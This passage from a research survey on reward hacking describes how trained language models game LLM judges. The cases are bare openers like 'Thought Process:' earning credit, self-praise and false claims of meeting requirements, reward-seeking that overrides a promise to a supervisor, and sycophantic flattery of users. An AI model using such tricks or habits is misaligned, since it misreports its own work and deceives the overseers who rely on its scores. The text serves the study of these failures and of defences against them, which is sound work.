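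The clean judge was a reasonable standard of quality in these runs. When two of the researchers graded responses from 24 training steps by hand, their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095. The size of the bonus limits the results more seriously, since half the judge's scale is probably more than most natural phrases earn. All the runs also used one small policy, so the step numbers can't be used to predict when a larger model would start hacking. The same runs later served as a test for an automatic hacking detector.

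### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar process in commercial models, although the habit was using certain words rather than adding a preamble. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175 percent and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increase was even larger with GPT-5.4.

The company traced much of it to "Nerdy", an optional personality whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT's output.

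During reinforcement learning, one reward signal was meant to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI compared the scores of outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with those of other outputs for the same task. In 76.2 percent of the audited datasets, the Nerdy reward favoured the outputs that mentioned the creatures. OpenAI calls this uplift, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the word, as adding it to an otherwise unchanged response would. Outputs that mention goblins may be more playful throughout, and the reward may have been for the playfulness. The word could spread in either case, because the optimiser reinforces everything in a high-scoring response.

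OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without them. The same weights produce both kinds of response, so an update that makes a word more likely under one set of instructions can also make it more likely without those instructions.

The habit could also spread through reused training data. Developers often take responses a model wrote during reinforcement learning and use them for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and the investigation found the same habit with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

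OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, so OpenAI added an instruction not to mention them to Codex, its coding tool. The creature examples in the fine-tuning data are a plausible cause of the increase, though OpenAI's account has no comparison run without them. If they are the cause, removing a faulty reward won't remove a phrase that is already in the next model's training data.

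### Acting on what graders are said to like

In the GRPO example, the policy doesn't need any information about the reward. The opener appears by chance, and the optimiser makes it more likely because responses that contain it score higher. A model might also use a phrase because it learned from its training text that graders like it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built such a model at Anthropic for an auditing game, in which teams of researchers tried to work out what was wrong with it. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on about 520,000 synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. Several of the biases concerned phrases like those discussed here. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to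 summaries in which the assistant said it had enjoyed the text, and to answers about politics in which it urged the user to vote.

The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, first with example responses and then with reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model. They never deliberately rewarded the other five, which included complimenting users who write in Chinese. The table shows how often the model exploited a bias when it had the opportunity.

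| Stage | 47 rewarded biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

When the researchers left out the documents but kept the rest of the training, the held-out rate finished at only 20 percent, so the model seems to have used the information about graders in the documents. A few of the example responses had contained held-out behaviours by mistake, so the researchers also tried a run without the examples, and the held-out rate still rose. Even in that run, reinforcement learning could reward a held-out behaviour that happened to appear alongside a rewarded one.

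Marks and colleagues also put a news article about a new bias, such as a preference for code blocks, into the prompt. The article attributed the bias either to reward models or to a group such as mathematicians. After the training, the model was more likely to follow the bias if the article attributed it to reward models.

Chance still played a part, because information about what graders like helps only if it affects what the model writes. In the run without examples, the first starting model applied the biases so rarely that reinforcement learning had little to reinforce, and the researchers had to switch to a version that applied them more often.

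In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the work with Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the model directly on pairs of high- and low-reward responses instead of using reinforcement learning, and it again exploited held-out biases. One of its answers, about photosynthesis, ended by recommending documentaries and urging the user to stay informed about scientific progress. The documents had described both kinds of ending as earning high scores from reward models.

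These models were built to chase reward. To find out whether ordinary reinforcement learning has a similar effect, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during its training, before any safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader preferred one coding style and users preferred the alternative, and in the other set the preferences were reversed. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use a given style:

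$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader likes } f,\ \text{users dislike } f) - R(\text{grader dislikes } f,\ \text{users like } f)$$

$R$ is the rate at which a copy uses style $f$, such as double quotation marks. A positive gap means the model follows the grader over the user, which the researchers call reward-seeking. They ran the same test with OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law in place of users.

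Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence increased from the early versions of o3 to the late ones. The change was much smaller in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. In a further test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when the documents said that the grader valued finished tasks over honesty, and 9 percent of the time when they said that the grader valued honesty. The figures for an early version were 40 and 24 percent.

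The same measure rose in a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. For one coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was only 2 points in the original and 15 in the cheating version.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified that party, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. The tests covered coding tasks and two honesty scenarios, but not stock phrases in chat. The size of the trend also varied between evaluations.

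*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, notes that a model can hack its reward through a narrow habit without reasoning about the reward. Chance and reinforcement are enough to explain the CHERRL results and the goblins. A reward-seeking model might instead adopt a phrase as soon as it read a description of what the grader rewards, and drop it when it had reason to think nobody was grading.

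## Can an opening phrase earn the reward without an answer?

In most of the cases so far, the rewarded phrase came with an answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the model stopped giving answers and earned the reward with an opening phrase alone, even though the judge had the correct answer for comparison.

### A policy that stopped answering

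The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the same family with ten times as many parameters. The judge received each question with the policy's response and a reference answer known to be correct. It replied YES if the two answers matched, for a reward of 1, and NO otherwise, for a reward of 0.

The run used 30,000 questions, with four responses to each. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence from the reference model rose sharply. The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. Its whole response was "Thought Process:" to 94 percent of them and "Let's solve this problem step by step." to another 3 percent. The judge accepted about 90 percent of the responses.

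Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had seen a similar failure two months earlier, in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They fine-tuned a small judge to check mathematical answers and used it to score any response that a rule-based checker had rejected. The fine-tuning made the judge more accurate on a fixed test. But after about 450 training steps, the policy's reward jumped, and GPT-4o's marks for its responses later fell steeply. The policy had learned to write a single "{" or a long run of gibberish. Without fine-tuning, the same judge was less accurate on the fixed test, but the policy trained against it didn't collapse.

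### How often judges accept an empty response

To see how common the weakness was, Zhao and colleagues tested judges on ten responses they called "master keys". Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark. The other six were openers, including the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The researchers used each one as the entire response to questions from five benchmarks, three of them in mathematics. They instructed the general-purpose judges to reply NO if a solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous.

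A judge's false positive rate is the share of wrong or empty answers that it accepts as correct. The table gives the average rate over all phrases and benchmarks, and the highest rate for any single phrase on a single benchmark.

| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
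| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Omni-Judge and General-Verifier are models trained specifically to check answers. All nine judges date from 2024 or 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

The rates behind these averages vary widely by subject. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a blank space as the answer to 57.7 percent of the high-school competition problems in the MATH benchmark, but to none of the questions in a benchmark covering many subjects.

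The results also depend on how the test is designed. Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of empty or misleading response on Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted an average of only 1.2 percent of the responses. Their prompts, phrases and questions differed from those in the other study, and neither study shows which difference mattered.

### Larger judges, more reasoning and missing questions

Larger judges did not reliably accept fewer empty responses. Zhao and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, and the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest. But it was useless as a judge, because its agreement with GPT-4o on ordinary responses was only 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The share of empty responses accepted rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

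The researchers suspect that the largest judges solve the question themselves, compare the reference answer with their own solution, and reply YES because the two match, whatever the policy wrote. To test this, they removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer. In a separate test, they had the judge reason step by step before its verdict and took the majority of five sampled verdicts. The table gives average false positive rates for Qwen2.5-72B.

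| Benchmark | Standard prompt | Question removed | Reasoning and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 87.6% | 0.0% | 95.5% |
| MATH (high-school competition) | 78.7% | 2.8% | 81.0% |
| AIME (harder competition) | 54.0% | 0.0% | 38.1% |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 34.5% |

In mathematics, removing the question almost eliminated the errors. The results with reasoning also fit the explanation, because the judge made the most errors on the easiest problems, which it was most likely to solve itself. But on NaturalReasoning, the judge still accepted half of the empty responses without seeing the question, so there must be another cause. Removing the question also has a drawback outside mathematics, where a judge often needs it to decide whether two differently worded answers are equivalent.

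Reasoning and voting made the smaller Qwen2.5-7B much worse, raising its average from 12.6 to 40.4 percent, but they helped the Llama judges on most benchmarks. The experiment introduced both techniques together, so it can't separate their effects. Voting among samples from one judge is a weak ensemble, because every vote comes from the same weights and is likely to share the same bias.

### Teaching a judge to reject first sentences

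As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues trained a judge on examples of openers without answers. They started with an existing set of 160,000 examples, each with a question, a response, a reference answer and a YES or NO label. The labels came from Qwen2.5-72B, the model that had accepted the openers in the collapsed run.

The researchers picked 20,000 of these questions at random and had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually restates the task without solving any of it. One begins, "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average". They labelled all 20,000 sentences NO, added them to the original examples, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on the combined set. The added data contained none of the ten test phrases.

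The resulting judges, called Master-RMs, almost never accepted those phrases. The 7B version had an average acceptance rate of 0.1 percent and a highest rate of 2.9 percent. The 32B version averaged 0.8 percent, with a highest rate of 5.4 percent.

The added first sentences explain only part of the improvement. An earlier judge, built from the same 7B model with only the original 160,000 examples, already averaged 1.1 percent, compared with 12.6 percent for the model before fine-tuning, though the prompts also differed. The added sentences reduced the worst remaining weakness from 11.5 to 2.9 percent.

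Master-RM-7B did about as well as the earlier judge in tests, even though the many extra NO labels in its training might have taught it to reject correct answers. Its accuracy on VerifyBench, a test of answer checking, was 94.5 percent, against 95.0 for the earlier judge. On the harder version, its accuracy was 84.4 percent, against 82.5. Its agreement with human graders was 0.90, against 0.91.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic grading, that Zhao and colleagues evaluated Master-RM only on fixed responses. Zhao's team didn't repeat the collapsed training run with Master-RM as the judge.

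### Replacing an answer or accompanying one

An opener can replace the answer, as in the collapsed run, or it can accompany an answer that the policy still writes. The two pay under different conditions. Take a judge that makes no errors except those the phrase causes. Let $a$ be the share of questions that the policy answers correctly, $q$ the share of bare phrases that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts once the phrase is added. The changes in average reward are

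$$\text{replacing: } q - a \qquad\qquad \text{accompanying: } (1 - a)\,f$$

Suppose the policy answers 40 percent of questions correctly and the judge accepts 67 percent of opening phrases with no answer. Replacing every answer with such a phrase raises the average reward from 0.40 to 0.67 and cuts true accuracy to zero. If the policy were right 80 percent of the time, the same switch would lower its reward. The switch therefore raises the reward on questions that the policy usually gets wrong.

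Adding the phrase raises the reward of any policy that still makes mistakes. With $f$ at 0.2, the weaker policy's reward rises from 0.40 to 0.52 and the stronger one's from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy doesn't change at first. But a correct answer now earns only $1 - f$ more than a wrong one, so the incentive to be correct weakens as $f$ grows and disappears when $f$ reaches 1.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Gupta and Joshi trained policies on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted certain responses. Accuracy reached 85.6 percent without the planted error, but it levelled off at 64.3 percent when the opener "Certainly" could trigger the error and fell to 0.6 percent when the word "python" could. The policy didn't exploit an error that occurred only half the time.

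A model can also use the same opener for every question. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tested whether a shared trick is more dangerous than a separate one for each prompt. It used 64 prompts, each of which accepted exactly one wrong string, and varied how many prompts shared the same string. Sharing could either amplify or suppress hacking.

### Natural strings, alone and after a wrong answer

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) measured both threats on the same judges. They searched the short strings that a language model is likely to write and kept those that changed a judge's verdict from "No" to "Yes". These strings matter for training because a policy could plausibly produce them by chance.

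When the strings replaced the answer, at least one string in the pool fooled the judge on more than 90 percent of questions in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and benchmark, across six general-purpose judges. A pool could contain hundreds of strings, and the median success rate for a single string was 30 percent. Some ordinary words did far better. "Okay," by itself led Qwen3-30B to accept 50 to 87 percent of the responses it should have rejected, depending on the benchmark.

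The researchers then placed strings after a wrong answer instead. A success by any string in the pool still counted, but the success rates were much lower.

| Judge | Fooled by a string after a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.0% |

A likely reason is that the judge can easily see when a wrong answer doesn't match the reference, while a bare opener contains nothing that contradicts the reference. The test added the strings at the end of the response, so it doesn't show how often an opener before a wrong answer would earn the reward.

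Policies can learn to add text that gets a wrong result accepted. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for language model agents, describes an agent that learned during training to put increasingly complex code into its output, and the LLM judge wrongly accepted the results. Adding a style check stopped this.

### Training against a hardened judge

Li and colleagues also used their strings to train judges to reject them. They fine-tuned each judge on 10,000 examples, half of which were correct answers in untidy formats. The other half, labelled as wrong, included bare strings, realistic wrong answers and strings embedded in plausible solutions. Qwen3-30B's false positive rate fell from 98.3 to 0.4 percent on strings found with other model families, but it was still about 10 percent on strings from a new search.

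They then tested the judge in training, which Zhao and colleagues had not done. They trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with GRPO for 500 steps, using Qwen3-30B as the judge. Each of two benchmarks had ten runs with the original judge and ten with the hardened one. A run counted as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong responses out of 8,000.

| Result | MATH, original | MATH, hardened | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, hardened |
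|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Median false positives | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Correct responses | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

Nobody gave the policies any of the strings. The exploit they mostly found was the empty response, which accounted for 88 percent of the false positives with the original judge. In one MATH run, the policy wrote coherent solutions for 150 steps, then shorter ones, and by step 170 it wrote nothing. The hardened judge was trained on strings from the search, yet it wrongly accepted only 74 empty responses across the 20 runs, compared with 11,594 for the original.

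Even with the hardened judge, two MATH runs ended with responses averaging under 30 words, and one GSM8K run ended with empty responses. This may be because GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every response is empty and rejected.

### Where the hacking persisted

A stronger 7B policy exploited the original judge less, but the judge still accepted 96, 164 and 191 wrong responses in three MATH runs. None of the runs reached the threshold for collapse, but about 15 percent of the accepted responses were wrong. The replacement formula predicts the direction of this change, since a policy that solves more problems has less to gain from giving up on them.

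With General-Verifier as the judge, all five runs collapsed, and about half of all responses were false positives. This judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict. When a response ended without giving an answer, the judge supplied one in its reasoning and then approved the response.

Tests on fixed strings had shown little sign of this. In Li and colleagues' replacement test, General-Verifier accepted fewer than 4 percent of responses on every benchmark. Li and colleagues also recorded no errors on AIME problems with the ten phrases from Zhao and colleagues, who had reported an 87 percent false positive rate on AIME for "Thought process:" alone. Neither study explains the difference.

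Omni-Judge, by contrast, was highly vulnerable to the strings from the search, but the 0.5B policy never produced the ones that worked, and training didn't collapse even without hardening. This run therefore couldn't show whether hardening helps Omni-Judge in training. Huang and colleagues found something similar. Before fine-tuning, their judge accepted empty symbols 23.6 percent of the time in a fixed test, but their policy didn't hack it in training. They suspect the policy was too weak to exploit it.

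Huang and colleagues recommend judges that give a verdict directly, because misleading text can't steer reasoning the judge never writes. One such judge, xVerify, stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's marks throughout a training run. But policies collapsed when trained against Qwen3-30B, which also gave its verdict in a single token. xVerify's training on correct and incorrect answers may have mattered more than the form of its verdict.

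## Can a policy raise its score by praising its own answer?

A self-assessment takes one sentence and fits any prompt, so reinforcement learning should find it easily. In three studies, researchers at Meta and Alibaba reported policies that praised their own answers, but only one study measured how much the reward depended on the praise. Two of the three studies come from Meta and share two authors, so they aren't fully independent. Liu and colleagues found refusals that cited a made-up policy, and these also contained self-praise. Wang and colleagues' self-praising policies don't count as another case, because the researchers had added a bonus for self-praise.

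### "A perfect response"

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. An LLM judge checked each response against a rubric that had a yes/no question for each instruction. The reward was 1 if the judge answered yes to every question and 0 otherwise. In early experiments, the policy began to add statements such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!"

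An all-or-nothing reward makes such a general claim valuable. Suppose a rubric has seven questions, and the judge answers yes to each with 90 percent probability, independently of the others. The average reward is $0.9^7$, or 0.48. If a general claim at the end of the answer raises each probability to 95 percent, the average reward rises to 0.70.

The team first replaced the judge. It fine-tuned another copy of Maverick to match the verdicts of human annotators, who had recorded a verdict and a reason for each rubric question. The new judge's agreement with people was 0.728 on a scale where 1 is perfect, up from 0.515 for the old judge and about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini. The team also added two questions to every rubric. One asks whether the response is free of odd additions such as "very verbose self-evaluation", and the other asks whether the last sentence is complete. Under the all-or-nothing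 rule, a response that fails either question gets no reward.

He et al. write that the added questions fully solved the problem, but their evidence for each change is a pair of sample responses. In one pair, a teacher asks for a few jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. The policy trained without the two questions offers jokes "that meet your requirements" and follows each one with a note on which requirements it meets. It then adds a paragraph on how well the set follows the instructions, announces a revision and repeats the jokes until the text breaks off. The revision is supposed to make the second joke mention the number 3, but that joke already mentioned it. The policy trained with the two questions writes five jokes and stops.

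The other pair compares the two judges on a birthday invitation that was supposed to contain only five exclamation marks. With the original judge, the policy wrote an invitation with 14, claimed it had five, and then produced one rewrite after another. With the fine-tuned judge, the policy made no such claim, but its invitation still had ten.

The complete method raised Maverick's score on the team's own benchmark from 51.4 to 58.1 percent. The study doesn't report how often self-assessments appeared with or without either change. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) cites the observation as an early sign of trouble and notes that the field still lacked a systematic study.

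Moonshot AI also added "prescriptive" rubrics, meant to eliminate reward hacking, when it trained Kimi K2. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model ranked its own responses by comparing them in pairs under these and other rubrics. Unless a rubric was mandatory, the model could weigh it against its own prior preferences, so a rule against a phrase would not always decide the comparison. The report's account of this training includes no run without the prescriptive rubrics, so their effect is unknown.

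### Justifications in creative writing

In *Writing-Zero*, a study of Chinese creative writing at Alibaba, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that policies added long explanations of how well their text met the request, even when it didn't. They trained one policy with a reward model trained on about 200,000 preference pairs, and another with an LLM judge that wrote its own criteria, compared two responses in words, and gave each a score from 0 to 10. The table compares both policies with a model fine-tuned on example responses.

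| Model | Mean response length | Mean length of redundant explanation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the reward model | 1,872 | 417 | 22% |
| Trained with the pairwise judge | 1,292 | 58 | 4% |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 1,251 | 125 | 10% |

The pairwise judge may not account for the whole difference between the two runs, because they also used different training algorithms. The run with the reward model used GRPO. The other run picked one response from each group at random, compared the rest with it, and gave each a reward of 1 for winning or −1 otherwise. The study doesn't report how much explanation the starting model wrote, so the table can't show how much either run added or removed.

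"Redundant explanation" is broader than self-praise. Some of the study's examples come from a second pair of policies that started from the fine-tuned model, one trained with the reward model and the other with the pairwise judge. One prompt asks for a message that comforts a heartbroken friend with food metaphors. The reward-model policy labels its message as emotionally intelligent, then adds an analysis praising its balance of empathy and distance, while the pairwise-judge policy writes only the message. But when the prompt asks for a farewell card to a cat, both policies explain their choices, which someone adapting the card might find useful.

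The reward model was more accurate than the pairwise judge on fixed tests, but training with it produced a worse policy. The reward model picked the preferred response in 64.7 percent of pairs on one of the team's writing tests and 62.8 percent on another, compared with 57.5 and 54.8 percent for the judge. The policy trained with the reward model produced some unreadable responses and scored 2.83 on the team's test set, compared with 3.84 for the policy trained with the judge. WritingBench, a public benchmark, did not reveal these problems. The same policy scored 8.87 on it, higher than any other model in the comparison.

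Jia and colleagues also had people compare the second pair of policies on 166 prompts. The policy trained with the pairwise judge won 28 comparisons, lost 18 and tied 120, so people usually saw little difference between the two.

### How a claim can satisfy a rubric

The clearest example of a claim that earns the marks meant for an answer is the physics derivation in *OPD Before RL* that a policy described but never supplied. The task was to derive a Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each arrangement of particles, under the condition that the particles stay a minimum distance apart. The derivation needs the partition function $Z$, a sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Another policy did write it out:

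$$Z = \sum_{\{n_i\}} e^{-\beta \sum_{i=1}^{M} n_i \epsilon_i}$$

Here $n_i$ indicates whether site $i$ is occupied, $\epsilon_i$ is the energy of a particle there, and $\beta$ depends on the temperature. The policy also restricted the sum to arrangements in which neighbouring particles are more than $D$ sites apart. The judge gave this response 0.648.

The policy that supplied no derivation wrote, "The combinatorial count is first presented, followed by the partition function Z". It described the rest of the derivation in the same way, claimed its answer was at least 7,000 words long, and received a score of 1.000.

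A reader can use the first response to calculate the case of two particles on five sites, with $D = 1$ and the same energy everywhere. Of the ten ways to place the particles, the four that put them side by side are excluded, and each of the remaining six has a probability of 1/6. The second response mentions a count but doesn't help the reader get to six.

Now suppose the rubric has this invented item, worth 10 points: "The response derives the partition function under the separation constraint." The actual judge received the conversation and the whole rubric, and had to return true or false for each item, without an explanation. To mark this item true, the judge looks for something in the response that corresponds to it. A claim to have done the derivation can be easier to match than the derivation itself. The second response makes that claim in nearly the same words as the item, but to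 match the first response, the judge has to recognise what the formula is and check that it respects the constraint.

The type of item probably matters too. One real item, for a question about the pH of water, requires the response to mention that water's auto-ionisation absorbs heat. A response that claims to have mentioned this has, in effect, mentioned it. But claiming to have given a derivation, a calculation or a worked example doesn't provide one, so self-assessments should earn the most undeserved reward on items that require these. The study doesn't break its results down by type of item, so this is a prediction.

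The policy can write such claims without seeing the rubric. The rubric's requirements usually appear in the question, and a sentence like "The response meets the rubric criteria" refers to every item at once. Shan and Shao interpret rubric exploitation as overfitting to one fixed set of criteria. This fits a policy that has learned the keywords of a particular rubric, but a general claim of success works with any rubric. Varying the criteria would do little to stop such claims, because the mistake lies in how the judge treats them.

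### Grading without credit for claims

The two policies in this example had the same kind of reinforcement learning, with Qwen3-32B as the judge, but their earlier training differed. The policy that only described its derivation had learned to imitate complete answers written by a larger model. The other had gone through on-policy distillation, in which the larger model guides the policy while the policy writes its own responses.

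After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the researchers ran a keyword search for references to the rubric and statements about a response's own correctness, structure, length or numerical requirements. The search flagged 3,082 of the imitation-trained policy's 4,096 responses (75.2 percent) and 1.7 percent of the distilled policy's.

The same judge regraded the flagged responses without giving credit for claims alone, and it had to quote supporting text for every content item it marked as satisfied. The researchers checked the quotations and removed credit if the quoted text was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer. Responses that the search hadn't flagged kept their original scores.

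| Scoring of the imitation-trained policy | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.830 |
| After regrading | 0.422 |
| After regrading and checks on quotations | 0.404 |

Since only the flagged responses could change, their average score must have fallen by about 0.57. Nearly all of the drop came before the checks on quotations, so the judge could usually tell a claim from real content once it was instructed to. The new instructions ruled out credit for claims and also required quotations, so the result doesn't show which change helped more.

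The distilled policy's score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The judge regraded only 1.7 percent of that policy's responses, so an overall drop of 0.005 means an average drop of about 0.3 per regraded response. The small overall drop can't show how the judge would have scored the other 98 percent under the new instructions. If those instructions make the judge stricter about everything, some of the imitation-trained policy's drop in score has nothing to do with self-assessment.

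A second test avoids this problem by having GPT-4o-mini regrade all the responses to 500 science questions kept out of training. Its instructions listed five shortcuts: addressing the grader, vouching for the response, planning content without supplying it, copying the criteria's wording, and padding. Under the same instructions, a boastful sentence could not cancel real evidence elsewhere in the response. The distilled policy scored higher than the imitation-trained policy at both sizes, with 0.735 against 0.682 at 3 billion parameters and 0.829 against 0.815 at 7 billion.

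The distilled policy also wins in this test, but by a much smaller margin than 0.889 to 0.404. The scores may come from different points in training, and GPT-4o-mini may grade more leniently. The drop by half at step 600 is strong evidence that claims were earning reward in that run, but it doesn't show how much damage they do in general.

By step 600, the judge's original scores had also stopped distinguishing between many of the responses. In 41.2 percent of groups, all eight of the imitation-trained policy's responses had full marks, so a response with a real derivation would gain no advantage over one that only claimed to include it.

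The researchers used the stricter instructions only to evaluate responses, not as a training reward. A policy trained against them might learn to answer properly, or it might learn to write text that passes as evidence when quoted.

### Why the starting model mattered

During preparation, the larger model could see the rubric, while the smaller model saw only the question. For imitation, the larger model wrote four answers to each question, with instructions to maximise the rubric score without mentioning the rubric or the scoring. The smaller model learned to reproduce these answers. For distillation, the smaller model wrote the response and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next token.

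*OPD Before RL* suggests that a larger model told to maximise its score may include claims of success alongside real answers. The smaller model would then copy these claims, and reinforcement learning could reward them from the start. This is plausible because GRPO spreads a phrase much sooner if the policy already writes it fairly often. Counting the claims in the larger model's answers would test the explanation directly.

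In another run, the larger model's new instructions were to use the rubric to write a complete answer, with no mention of maximising a score. After imitation and reinforcement learning, the policy learned a different trick, which was to write instructions for an answer. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss the effect on performance but did neither itself, and the judge gave it 30 points out of 30.

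The researchers flagged responses in which at least five bullet points began with words like "Discuss" or "Provide". By step 896, these made up 42.6 percent of the policy's responses, and regrading reduced the policy's mean score from 0.677 to 0.362. The rule can also flag genuine step-by-step advice, so the percentage is approximate. Still, removing the instruction to maximise the score did not prevent reward hacking. The larger model still had access to the rubric, and such an outline reads much like a rubric rewritten as commands.

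Distillation also differed from imitation in other ways, such as leaving the policy with more varied output in the study's tests on health questions. The comparison therefore shows that the preparation mattered, but not which part of it. The judge was equally easy to fool in both runs. The 1.7 percent figure means that the distilled policy had not adopted the trick by step 600, though it might have with longer training.

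### Compliments to the user

A response that begins "Great question!" praises the user rather than its own answer. This opener gives a rubric judge no evidence that the response meets any criterion, so it can earn reward only if the scorer gives higher scores to a flattering tone. The LLM judges tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues chose flattering rewrites far more often than people or reward models did.

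To find out how common excessive praise is in finished models, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, compared the praise in a response with the praise that the user had earned:

$$\text{excess} = \max(0,\ P - W), \qquad W = \alpha\, \sigma\big(\beta_0 + \beta_1 (V - E)\big)$$

$P$ is the total strength of the praise and $W$ is the amount deserved. $V$ is the quality of what the user wrote and $E$ is the quality expected from that person, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ set the standard. The researchers calculated excess praise separately for the person, the effort and the result, then took a weighted sum of the three.

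In an invented example, $\alpha$ is 1, $\beta_0$ is 0 and $\beta_1$ is 2, and a child and an engineer both solve a simple sum, so $V$ is 1. If $E$ is 0.25 for the child and 0.95 for the engineer, the child deserves praise of 0.82 and the engineer 0.52. Praise with a strength of 0.7 is within what the child deserves but exceeds what the engineer deserves by 0.18. A stock compliment has the same strength for everyone, so a policy that opens every response with one will overpraise some users.

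The researchers fitted the constants to their own judgments of responses from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. By this standard, praise was excessive in 12.0 percent of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1 percent from GPT-5.4, 29.0 percent from Qwen3 30B and 32.3 percent from DeepSeek V4 Flash. When users gave their views on moral questions, the rate rose to 41.9 percent for Claude, 53.9 percent for GPT-5.4 and 67.7 percent for DeepSeek. Claude's rate was 1.3 percent in economics and 0.3 percent in chemistry.

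These rates depend on what counts as praise. Two experienced schoolteachers, given only a definition of praise, agreed with the researchers' labels at an average of 0.454, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The rates also include praise anywhere in a response, so they don't show how much of it comes in the opening words.

Vennemeyer and colleagues did not test whether reward caused the praise. Reward could explain the difference between subjects, because moral questions usually have no answer key and developers are more likely to need a learned reward for them. But people also compliment one another's opinions more readily than their chemistry answers, and a model could pick up that habit from its original training text or from example conversations. To show that reward was responsible, researchers would need to measure praise before and after reinforcement learning,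 and how much a compliment increased the reward used in that training.

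## Do disclaimers, refusals and claims of identity raise reward?

Disclaimers and refusals can raise reward when the scorer rewards caution, though they seem less likely to do so than self-praise because they offer the reader less. In the best-documented case, a policy refused harmless requests and received high scores for it. The evidence on disclaimers is weaker, and the evidence on claims of identity comes only from tests on fixed text.

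### Reassurance and canned refusals in early assistants

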